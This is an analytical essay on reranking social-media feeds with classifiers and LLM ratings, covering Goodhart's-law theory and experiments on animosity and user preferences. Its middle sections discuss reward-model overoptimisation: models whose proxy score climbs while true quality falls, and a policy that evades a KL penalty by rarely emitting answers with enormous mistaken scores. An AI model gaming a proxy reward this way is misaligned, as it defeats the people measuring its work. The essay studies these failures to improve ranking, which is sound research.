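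According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), noise seems the easiest of these problems to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the correction multiplies every score by 0.75, which makes the expectations realistic but leaves the order of the posts unchanged. The order changes only if the classifier is noisier for some posts than for others. Suppose its correlation with quality is 0.75 in English and 0.6 in Hindi, and average quality is the same in both. A Hindi post with a score of 2.5 then has an expected quality of 1.5 and should rank below an English post with a score of 2.2, whose expected quality is 1.65.

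### Rare but enormous errors

The calculation changes if a few errors are far larger than a normal distribution would plausibly produce. Suppose a bug adds 10 standard deviations to the score of one post in 1,000, regardless of quality. The correlation between score and quality drops only from 0.75 to 0.72, and a test set of 200 random posts has an 82% chance of containing no affected post. But the affected posts now fill the top 0.1%, whose average quality falls from 2.53 to 0, the same as for posts picked at random. The average quality of the top 1% falls less, from 2.0 to 1.8.

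If a bug adds a fixed amount to the scores of some posts, stricter selection eventually picks the best of those posts. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, because a still larger error is always possible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selection can then become useless. If the score is the sum of quality and error, the average quality of the selected posts can eventually return to the average of all posts as the platform keeps raising the score a post needs.

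Their theorem assumes that error and quality are independent, that average quality is finite, and that extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error. It also assumes that when two errors add up to a very large total, the cause is nearly always one huge error rather than two big ones. Under these conditions, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to error and gives no information about the post's quality. If the errors have thin enough tails and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection raises average quality indefinitely.

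El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. No classifier in this field comes close to that, so whether it is safe to select only the top-scoring items depends largely on whether real errors have heavy tails.

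The evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, models trained to predict how much people would like a chatbot's answer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Feed classifiers often give scores between 0 and 1, but they can still make enormous errors. If a quality is rare, nearly all posts score close to 0, and wrongly giving one of them 0.9 can be an error of many standard deviations.

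The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a classifier that rewards length makes its largest errors on long posts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, average quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger, however the two are related. But in an example where the largest errors fall on the worst items, selection pushes quality towards its minimum. A feed could resemble that example if spammers were best at producing posts that the classifier overrates.

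### When the score leaves something out

Even a score with no random error can cause harm if it leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a recommender whose designer wants to maximise the sum of four things: ad revenue, high-quality engagement, diverse content and community health. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and community health is the hardest. The designer has the recommender maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The table applies their formulas to invented starting values, with no value allowed below zero.

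| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community | What the recommender counts | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the recommender gains four points on the things its objective counts and loses only two on the others. After that, it gains another 4.1 points but loses ten. A platform that tracked only its own objective would see steady improvement throughout, and a short trial might confirm that users were better off.

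Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits something valuable eventually makes total value arbitrarily low. The things people value must compete for limited resources, the trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile, and something omitted must be able to fall far enough. The theorem is a better guide to the direction of the problem than to its size. In the table, diversity can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. Reranking also limits the damage, because the feed can be no worse than the worst selection from the available posts. And a ranker that gives the classifier a small weight never comes close to fully optimising the classifier's score.

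*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, points out that the argument about omitted values had already covered cases where pursuing one goal harms another. The heavy-tail argument is meant to show that a bad outcome is possible even when the goals don't conflict.

### Measured over-optimisation

These arguments imply that quality can peak and then decline as selection gets stricter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a decline in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, and they kept the answer that a small reward model scored highest.

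As n increased, the true score of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. The gain over choosing at random followed a simple formula:

gain = d(a − bd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far choosing the best of n departs from a random choice, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain is largest when d = a/(2b) and falls to zero when d is twice that. If a reward model did best when choosing among ten answers, its choices among about 740 would be no better than random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

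Normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because under such noise the true score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extreme values, for example when a reward model has learned to give longer answers higher scores and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

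Choosing the best of n answers is much like reranking, since in both cases a system picks from items that already exist. X's feed selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, which is roughly one in sixty if there are 3,000. If it sorted by a classifier's score alone, it would select about as strongly as choosing the best of sixty answers. Real feeds combine the classifier's score with many other terms, which weakens selection for that score. But a platform that also used the classifier to retrieve candidates from everything its users had posted would select far more strongly.

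The point at which quality peaks doesn't carry over to feeds. Posts in a feed vary much more than one model's answers to one prompt, and the "true" judge was also a model, so the experiment left out any gap between labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write answers that score well. This is a poorer comparison for short-term reranking, since a ranker can't write posts. It may be a better comparison for a platform whose authors have had months to learn what ranks well.

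### Twitter's engagement ranking and what users said they wanted

The research covered here includes no curve like Gao and colleagues' for a live feed, but one study compared a feed that selects heavily for engagement with one that doesn't. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel, and, if it was political, whether it expressed animosity towards the other side.

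| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Animosity towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users barely preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking to a list of recent tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones. Yet internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. These results are consistent with an objective that leaves out what readers want from political content. They don't establish over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the study compared only two rankings and doesn't show whether weaker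 selection for engagement would have served users better.

Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' content, and its labels led to the same broad conclusions as the readers' judgements. As with search systems, a model can judge well enough to compare two feeds even if it misjudges some posts.

The researchers then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, but almost entirely because the reordering removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Stated preferences reflect what readers want better than engagement does, but they omit the interests of the people being attacked.

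When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without animosity, hostile content fell sharply and the feed tilted less towards the reader's own side. This supports combining a preference score with a classifier for something that readers' answers leave out. The main caveat is that the pool of tweets was tiny, and a platform choosing from thousands might find civil ones from the other side that readers would be glad to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated each tweet immediately, so lasting effects are unknown.

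### When the platform or its authors change the posts

A ranker that only chooses among posts has little scope for errors about causation. The risk grows when the ranking changes what is being measured. A post at the top gets more replies partly because more people see it, so its replies may reflect its position rather than its quality. Recommendations can also change users' tastes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose preferences shifted in response to recommendations, and found that optimising the measured objective could become harmful. They argue that a test on a fixed dataset can't detect this because the data don't respond to the algorithm.

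Authors also respond to the ranking. Some search models overrate passages that contain the words of a query, so someone with an irrelevant page can repeat the queries people are likely to type. On social media, an author who loses reach for open insults can try sarcasm, misspellings or a picture of the insult. Authors can find out what works without access to the classifier, by posting several versions and watching which one spreads.

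Authors can make a rare classifier error common by learning to exploit it. In the earlier example, a bug affected one post in 1,000 and lowered the average quality of the top 1% only from 2.0 to 1.8. If authors discovered what triggers the bug and exploited it in one post in 100, those posts would fill the entire top 1%. The classifier would still do well on a test set collected before the discovery.

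But adaptation can also help. Stray and colleagues expect that their rerankings would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them, partly because creators would then have a reason to write different posts. An experiment with a browser extension can't test this effect on creators, because a few thousand participants are too small an audience for most of them to notice. Creators will probably do whichever is easier, becoming more civil or evading the classifier, so a classifier that is hard to fool has a benefit beyond its accuracy on existing posts.

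### Remedies in the ranking formula

**Capping the classifier's contribution.** Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents the catastrophic outcome in their theorem. In the example with the bug, if the platform counts every score above 3 as 3, the affected posts tie with the best ordinary posts instead of outranking them. If the platform then chooses among the tied posts at random, the average quality of the top 0.1% rises from 0 to about 1.4, compared with 2.5 without the bug. In a weighted sum, the other terms would break the ties, so with a low cap, predicted engagement would mostly determine which posts rank highest. A cap also doesn't correct errors in scores that fall below it.

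**Using several classifiers.** If two classifiers each have a correlation of 0.75 with quality and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.85, and the top 1% by that average has a quality of 2.26, compared with 2.0 for one classifier. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, quality rises only to 2.04. Two prompts for the same language model may well have errors that correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider combining measures a promising way to weaken Goodhart's law, but leave it to future research.

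Averaging also gives little protection against very large errors. A bug that adds 10 to one of the two scores still adds 5 to the average, which is enough to put a post at the top. Ranking by the lower of the two scores would prevent this unless the bug affected both, but it would also rank good posts too low whenever either classifier underrates them. Neither method accounts for a value that none of the classifiers measures.

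**Staying close to the existing ranking.** Developers of language models often penalise a new model for departing from the old one, with the difference measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors have heavy tails. A model can raise its average score with little penalty by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous, mistaken score and otherwise behaving normally. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the true score for a given amount of change.

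A feed has a similar loophole. A rule that 30 of the 35 posts must stay the same still allows five terrible posts at the top. Limiting how many places each post can move would close the loophole, but it would restrict good changes as much as bad ones, and it would keep the feed close to a ranking that readers may have disliked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a more targeted limit that holds everything the objective omits at its current level. In their model, any gain in the objective is then a real gain. A platform could hold the diversity of sources constant this way, but only if it can measure diversity, and it can't protect a value nobody has thought of.

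**Labelling the posts that reach the top.** Of these remedies, only fresh human labels can reveal an error the developers didn't anticipate. The developers can compare the labels with the calculation for noise. With a correlation of 0.75, average quality should be about 1.3 in the top 10%, 2.0 in the top 1% and 2.5 in the top 0.1%. With the bug, the human labels would average about 1.3, 1.8 and 0. Fifty labelled posts from the top 0.1% would be enough to expose the problem, which a random sample of 200 posts would probably miss. If quality levels off or drops near the top, the developers can cap the score at that point while they look for the cause.

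Platforms can also retrain the classifier on the new labels. Gao and colleagues estimate that, in reinforcement learning and under simplifying assumptions, each doubling of the number of training rounds with fresh labels adds the same amount to the final true score. More rounds don't reduce the ordinary loss caused by noise. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular updates to the objective can guarantee improvement if each update focuses on what people care about most at that moment and the system changes little between updates. Authors who change their tactics within days could outpace a platform that collects labels once a quarter.

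People who label single posts may also miss problems that the ranking doesn't account for. They can't see when ten good posts in a feed all make the same point, and if they are the feed's readers, they may approve of an attack on the other party. Some labels should therefore describe whole feeds, and some should come from the people the posts are about.

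## Does a feed ranked by a classifier affect people as a feed ranked by human labels does?

A platform that downranks hostile posts wants its users to feel less hostile. Even if its classifier agrees closely with human labels on the posts at the top of the feed, that agreement can't establish that users will feel less hostile.

Suppose researchers knew three things about each post: the classifier's score s, the human label h, and the post's effect y on its readers' animosity. Put all three on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If score and label have a correlation of 0.75, and label and effect have a correlation of 0.5, then

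s = 0.75h + e

y = 0.5h + u

Here e is the part of the score that is unrelated to the label, and u is the part of the effect that the label doesn't predict. If r is the correlation between e and u,

correlation of score and effect = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.57r

If the classifier's errors are uncorrelated with what the labels miss, r is 0 and the correlation between score and effect is 0.375. But r can be anything from −1 to 1, so that correlation can be anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.95.

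A negative r could arise if sarcasm upsets readers more than the labels suggest and the classifier underrates it. A positive r could arise if readers are angered by a calm call for the other party's voters to lose their jobs, and the classifier rates the post as hostile, contrary to Jia and colleagues' written rules. The classifier's rating would then predict the post's effect better than the label does.

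The score would be useless for reducing animosity if r were −0.65. That would be an unlucky coincidence, but agreement statistics can't rule it out. The score is certain to correlate positively with the effect only if the squares of the two known correlations, score with label and label with effect, add up to more than 1. If label and effect correlate at 0.5, score and label would have to correlate above 0.87. And 0.5 is probably too high for the effect of a single post. If it were 0.1, the correlation between score and effect could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.73.

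### Human labels first

Jia and colleagues therefore tested the feeds' effects on people as well as the ratings of posts, and they tested human-labelled feeds before GPT-4's. This order made sense because there would have been little reason to automate the labelling if the human-labelled feeds had had no effect. If those feeds had affected people and GPT-4's had not, the researchers would have suspected GPT-4's ratings.

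For the first experiment, in March 2023, the researchers recruited 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned them to seven groups of about 200. Six groups were to read 60 political posts, drawn from the same pool of 405 real Facebook posts, on a mock platform called PolitiFeed. This took about seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the opposing party on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers reversed the scale to measure animosity, so an animosity of 79 means a rating of 21.

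| Group | What people saw | Mean animosity | Difference from engagement feed | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feed | Only the survey | 70.1 | −8.1 | <0.001 |
| Downranking | Posts with high anti-democratic totals at the bottom | 73.3 | −5.0 | 0.02 |
| Chronological | Newest posts first | 73.6 | −4.8 | 0.02 |
| Remove and replace | Engagement order, with anti-democratic posts swapped for pro-democratic ones | 74.4 | −4.5 | 0.04 |
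| Content warnings | Engagement order, with anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | 75.0 | −3.2 | 0.10 |
| Ideologically balanced | Posts from both liberal and conservative sources | 77.5 | −1.0 | 0.65 |
| Engagement | Posts with the most reactions, comments and shares first | 78.7 | | |

(The differences adjust for party, so they don't exactly match the means.)

Downranking lowered animosity by 5 points compared with the engagement feed, which Jia and colleagues report as a Cohen's d of 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the downranking group would have lower animosity than a randomly chosen person from the engagement group about 57% of the time. The effect is small, though seven minutes is a short time to change how anyone feels about a political party.

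The evidence from March is weaker than the p-values suggest. Comparing many pairs of groups makes some differences look significant by luck, so the analysis plan called for a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The published values seem to be uncorrected. Downranking's difference of 4.97 has a standard error of 2.11, which gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.02. Correcting only for the three comparisons between a human-labelled feed and the engagement feed would raise it to 0.056.

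None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. The score that ranked the posts covered eight attitudes, but the experiment measured only two of them in people, and only animosity changed.

### GPT-4's feed against the human-labelled one

In June 2023, Jia and colleagues assigned 558 new participants to three groups. One saw the downranking feed built from human labels, one saw a downranking feed built from GPT-4's ratings, and one saw the engagement feed.

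| Feed | Mean animosity | Standard deviation | Cohen's d against engagement | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 68.96 | 23.33 | −0.27 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4's ratings | 69.32 | 22.59 | −0.25 | 0.036 |
| Engagement | 74.82 | 19.73 | | |

These p-values appear to include a correction, so the June experiment is better evidence for the human-labelled feed than the March experiment. It also shows why each experiment needs its own engagement group. Animosity was about four points lower in June than in March on both the engagement feed and the human-labelled feed, perhaps because the posts, all from January, were out of date by then. Comparing June's GPT-4 group with March's engagement group would have saved money, but the effect would have looked like 9.4 points instead of 5.5.

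Jia and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 feed replicated the original result. The data support one reading of this conclusion, that the feed leaves people with less animosity than an engagement feed does. If the three groups had 186 people each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.2 to 9.8 points.

The other claim is that the GPT-4 feed works as well as the human-labelled one, and the evidence for it is thin. The two means differ by only 0.36 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −4.3 to 5.0. GPT-4's feed could be 5 points worse, losing most of the human-labelled feed's 5.9-point effect, or it could be 4 points better. Its effect might be anywhere from a quarter of the human-labelled feed's to three times as large.

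### What an equivalence test would take

An equivalence test requires researchers to show that any difference between two feeds is small. Finding no significant difference does not show this, because a small enough experiment would find none between almost any two feeds.

Before they see the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Suppose they choose 3 points, about half the effect of the human-labelled feed. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that GPT-4's feed is at least 3 points worse and one of the hypothesis that it is at least 3 points better. They can reject both at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the feeds lies entirely between −3 and 3.

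In June, that interval ran from about −3.6 to 4.3, so the feeds would have failed. They would have passed only with a margin of at least 4.3 points, which would also allow a classifier to lose nearly three quarters of the benefit.

With a margin of 3 points, an experiment would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing if the two feeds were identical. A platform that would accept a classifier that does better than the labels can drop one of the two tests, which reduces the number to about 720. It could also ask people for their thermometer rating before they see the feed and adjust for it. If the earlier and later ratings had a 0.8 correlation, the full equivalence test would need about 360 people per group. But people who rate the other party, read political posts and then rate the party again may guess what the experiment is about.

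The confidence interval accounts for differences between people but not between sets of posts, so adding participants wouldn't show whether the result holds for other posts. Everyone read posts from the same inventory of 405, and the researchers had used 205 of those to refine GPT-4's prompts. On posts about a new scandal, GPT-4 might make different mistakes, and the two feeds might then differ in their effects. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with several sets of posts.

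Stray and colleagues and others have since tested classifiers in people's own feeds. A human-labelled version of such a feed is much harder to produce than one made from 405 old posts, because somebody would have to label each person's posts before that person saw them.

### What the other feeds reveal

Jia and colleagues predicted that the three feeds built from human labels would produce less animosity than both the engagement feed and the chronological feed. The prediction about the chronological feed failed. Downranking and chronological order differed by 0.17 points. This makes it harder to credit the classifier, because a platform can sort posts by date without any labels.

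The 95% interval for this difference runs from −4.7 to 4.4, so the same caution applies as to GPT-4's feed. Downranking may have a real advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. But the result suggests that much of the benefit came from dropping the engagement ranking. Jia and colleagues accept this, but reply that platforms may want to curate their feeds anyway, and that ranking with democratic attitudes in mind is then a less harmful way to do it. The reply is reasonable, though the advantage to the reader is uncertain. People were slightly more satisfied with the remove-and-replace feed than with the chronological one (d = 0.13), but the researchers found no such difference for downranking.

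People who saw no feed had the least animosity. Because the researchers assigned people at random, this group shows roughly how the others would have felt without PolitiFeed. On the most natural reading, the engagement feed raised animosity by about 8 points and the downranking feed raised it by about 3, although the 3-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Downranking therefore reduced animosity only in comparison with the engagement feed. The June experiment had neither a chronological group nor a group without a feed, so nobody knows how GPT-4's feed compares with either.

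A feed made up entirely of political posts is also far more political than most people's feeds. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts are political. At those rates, someone would have to scroll through about 1,000 tweets or 3,000 Facebook posts to see 60 political ones.

The participants rated the other party straight after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted. A study of Facebook during the 2020 US election gives some reason to doubt that it did, because Andrew Guess and colleagues found little sign that the feed algorithm altered affective polarisation. Jia and colleagues suggest that their experiments captured a more immediate reaction and used a stronger treatment on more partisan people. All three explanations are plausible, but they imply that the 5-point effect is a poor guide to what a platform would achieve.

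The experiments also don't establish the researchers' claim that downranking doesn't reduce engagement. In March, people spent 489 seconds on the downranking feed and 400 on the engagement feed, but the times varied so widely that the true difference could be anything from 76 seconds less on the downranking feed to 253 seconds more. The June times were closer, at 310 seconds for human labels, 326 for GPT-4 and 318 for engagement. But participants were paid and had agreed to read 60 posts, so their times can't show whether a bored user would close the app.

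The average effect may also hide differences between people. In March, downranking had an effect of d = 0.29 on weak partisans and 0.22 on strong ones. In June, the feed ranked by GPT-4 had effects of 0.26 and 0.14, and the feed ranked by human labels had effects of 0.44 and 0.18. Jia and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from weak partisans. The effect was larger for weak partisans in all three comparisons, but the analysis was unplanned, and the gap in March was only 0.07. The gap between the two June feeds among weak partisans is more interesting, because GPT-4 may have lost some of the benefit for the people who gained most, but with such small subgroups it may equally be noise.

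### The same labels behind a warning

Participants reacted differently to the content-warning feed than to the downranking feed, although both used the same human labels. They rated four statements from 1 to 7, including that the platform had threatened users' freedom to express themselves and that it had tried to manipulate them. People who saw content warnings perceived a greater threat than people who saw any other feed, with effects between d = 0.57 and d = 0.77. Downranking and replacing posts did not raise this concern.

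One possible explanation is that users notice a warning but not a lower position. Someone who sees a blurred post knows that the platform has judged it, while someone who never scrolls to the bottom of a feed doesn't see the posts that were moved there. If so, the result doesn't show that people approve of downranking. Users might make the same complaints if a platform told them about its hostility classifier, and testing this would require a group who knew about the reranking.

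Jia and colleagues also write that the warnings backfired among conservatives. Republicans' animosity averaged 74.7 with warnings and 72.4 on the engagement feed, while Democrats' animosity was almost 7 points lower with warnings than without. But the feeds' effects did not differ significantly between the parties (p = 0.40), so the backfire may not be real. The evidence for the finding about free speech is much stronger, and no measure of the labels' accuracy would have predicted that finding.

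### Recognising a value and being changed by it

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users notice when a feed is built around values such as caring or tradition. They collected posts from people's own X feeds and had GPT-4o rate them for Schwartz's 19 values. In their first experiment, 141 people each saw four pairs of feeds side by side. One feed in each pair held the 20 posts, out of roughly 270 candidates, that ranked highest for a value the person cared about. The other held the top 20 in X's order. The researchers named the value and asked which feed reflected it more.

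People chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they either recognised the value or guessed, they recognised it about 52% of the time. They identified the "caring" feed in 90% of trials, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others. X's own feed may already have been full of posts expressing some values, which would make the two feeds harder to tell apart.

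In a second experiment, 250 people set the values themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later picked out their own feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The rate across all participants was 63.4%, which on the same assumption means that they recognised their feed only about 27% of the time. That is surprisingly low, given that the order of the reranked posts had almost no correlation with X's order (a Kendall's tau of 0.06) among people who could move every slider.

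Recognition is a useful test because it covers everything from the classifier to the finished feed, and people can't pass it if GPT-4o's ratings are meaningless to them. But it measures only what people perceive in a feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether a "caring" feed made anyone more caring, and a reader could easily recognize the value without being affected by it. Conversely, the people whose animosity was lower after GPT-4's downranking may never have noticed anything unusual about the order of the posts.

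Satisfaction is a separate measure. Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used Alexandria, their tool for reranking X by up to 78 values. Ten preferred the full list of values to a shorter one, and several said they felt more in control of their feeds. One noticed less political content after changing the settings. Some also said that choosing values had made them think about what they wanted to see, but the menu could have had that effect without a classifier.

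To separate the effect of having sliders from the effect of the ranking, researchers could give some users sliders that secretly shuffle the posts at random. If those users felt just as much in control, the classifier's accuracy would have little to do with that feeling. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran a similar test of recognition. They asked some people to tell their chosen feed from a random shuffle, and the results were much the same as when the comparison was X's order.

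Kolluri and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, in which 257 people reranked their feeds for ten minutes, but it studied which values people choose. Their choices depended on which values they were offered. People who had only one short list of values gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, while people with all 78 values gave it 0.07, possibly because they preferred more specific values such as tolerance. A platform therefore can't treat a slider setting as a user's fixed preference, even if its classifier applies the setting perfectly.

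### Reranked news comments

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide, both from the *New York Times*. One group saw the comments in the newspaper's order. The other three saw the comments that a classifier scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories, respectively.

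On the political article, the constructiveness and curiosity rankings both made the comments seem more informative, trustworthy and interesting. On a four-point scale, the average trustworthiness rating rose from 1.89 to 2.35 with constructiveness and 2.33 with curiosity. Readers also thought a new commenter was less likely to get hostile replies.

The personal-stories classifier agreed best with human labels, with an AUC of 0.957 compared with 0.857 for constructiveness and 0.873 for curiosity, but ranking by it made no significant difference on the political article. A developer who chose the classifier with the highest AUC would therefore have chosen one with no significant effect on political comments. On the restaurant guide, ranking by personal stories did make the comments seem more informative, presumably because an account of a meal helps someone choose a restaurant. In a political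 discussion, some readers saw emotion or bias in such stories.

Each group in the experiment saw only one set of ten comments per article, so one unusually good comment could account for part of a difference. No group saw comments ranked by hand, so the experiment can't show how much the classifiers' errors mattered. Saltz and colleagues also asked readers about the comment section, not about themselves. On the parties, they asked how favourable the commenters seemed towards each party's voters. The constructiveness ranking raised that rating for Republicans from 2.24 to 2.62 out of 5, but readers could think the commenters more favourable to Republicans without liking Republicans any better themselves.

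The constructive comments also tended to be the longest, and some readers found them exhausting. None of the rankings made readers of the political article significantly more likely to say they would look at the comments on a similar article again.

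## What happens when classifiers rerank people's own feeds?

Jia and colleagues paid people to read through 60 old political posts. In their own feeds, people see posts about friends and football as well as politics, and they can leave whenever they like. Until recently, only the platforms could rerank real feeds (Piccardi, 2025). A browser extension gets around this by changing the feed after the platform sends it and before it appears on the screen.

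Two large field experiments have used classifiers to rerank people's own feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 users of X for ten days. Stray and colleagues studied 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months.

### From the platform's server to the screen

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of the X experiment, describe the procedure:

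1. When a participant opens the "For You" feed, X's server sends a batch of 35 posts, five of them ads. The extension catches the batch before the page displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server.
2. A small, fast classifier picks out the political posts.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, one for each of the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues used. The server flags a post that gets at least four yeses.
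4. The server changes the batch. For people who are meant to see less hostility, it pushes each flagged post down by its position times its number of yeses times ten, so a post in third place with five yeses drops 150 places. For people who are meant to see more, it inserts a flagged post at a random position. It draws this post from the 100 highest-scoring ones that X had recommended to other participants from the same party in the past day.
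5. The extension passes the new batch to the page. Control participants' posts take the same route but come back in X's order.

The last step equalises the delay between the treatment and control groups. Scoring adds about three seconds when someone first opens the feed, and if only the treated participants had to wait, they might use X less because it was slow. Stray and colleagues therefore had their server return every feed after 500 milliseconds. They also introduced the delay gradually over each user's first two weeks, before any reranking began, so that a sudden slowdown would not drive new users away.

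The need for speed also affects the classifier. Piccardi and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo partly because it was fast. If an answer took more than eight seconds, the server counted it as a no, so a slow connection could let a hostile post through.

Participants answered questions both inside and outside the feed. The in-feed surveys looked like posts with a yellow background and a slider. In the experiment that reduced hostility, they appeared just after the place where X had put a flagged post. Control participants had usually just scrolled past that post, while treated participants had not seen it. The in-feed surveys therefore measure an immediate reaction, while a questionnaire on the day after the experiment measures how much of that reaction lasted.

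Finally, the researchers checked dropout. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if the treatment drives some people away. Of the 1,662 people who enrolled in the X experiment, 1,256 finished. Treated and control participants left at similar rates, and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who left differed between the two groups.

### A week of more or less hostility on X

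Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. One reduced exposure to flagged posts and the other increased it, each with its own control group. Reranking began after three days without changes and lasted seven days. Participants were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be political. At the start, about 32% of the posts they viewed were political, and about one in ten posts in the feeds X had ranked for them already met the threshold for flagging.

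The table shows differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. All the scales run from 0 to 100, except in the first row.

| | Less exposure (727 people) | More exposure (529 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, next day | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
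| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The published version also reports a change in warmth of about 2 points in each direction, according to Northeastern University, where Jia works. The next-day results have p-values of 0.035 and 0.036, so neither is strong on its own. But the two experiments had different participants, and both results went in the predicted direction. Combining them gives a p-value of about 0.003.

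Feelings of calm and excitement did not change. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final questionnaire, which asked about emotions over the previous week. As in the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the effect on attitudes was limited to animosity; none of the other seven attitudes changed significantly in either experiment once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

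The two effects on warmth are surprisingly similar, given that one group saw 91% fewer flagged posts and the other only 23% more. The inserted posts came from the highest-scoring posts, so each may have had a stronger effect than an ordinary flagged post. The similarity could also be due to chance, since the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be proportional to the change in exposure.

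Few participants seem to have noticed the reranking. Seventy-four percent said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and the share was about the same in every group. This makes it less likely that people gave warmer ratings because they had guessed what the researchers wanted.

The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement, but that is weak evidence that reranking does a platform no harm. People in the reduced-exposure group spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in its control group (p = 0.10). A 10% drop, if real, would matter to any platform. The researchers also told participants to use X daily and reminded them every evening, so the experiment could hardly show whether people would lose the habit of opening the app.

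### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues asked other researchers to propose new rankings, chose three of the entries, and added two of their own. They call each system a ranker, although some replace or add posts.

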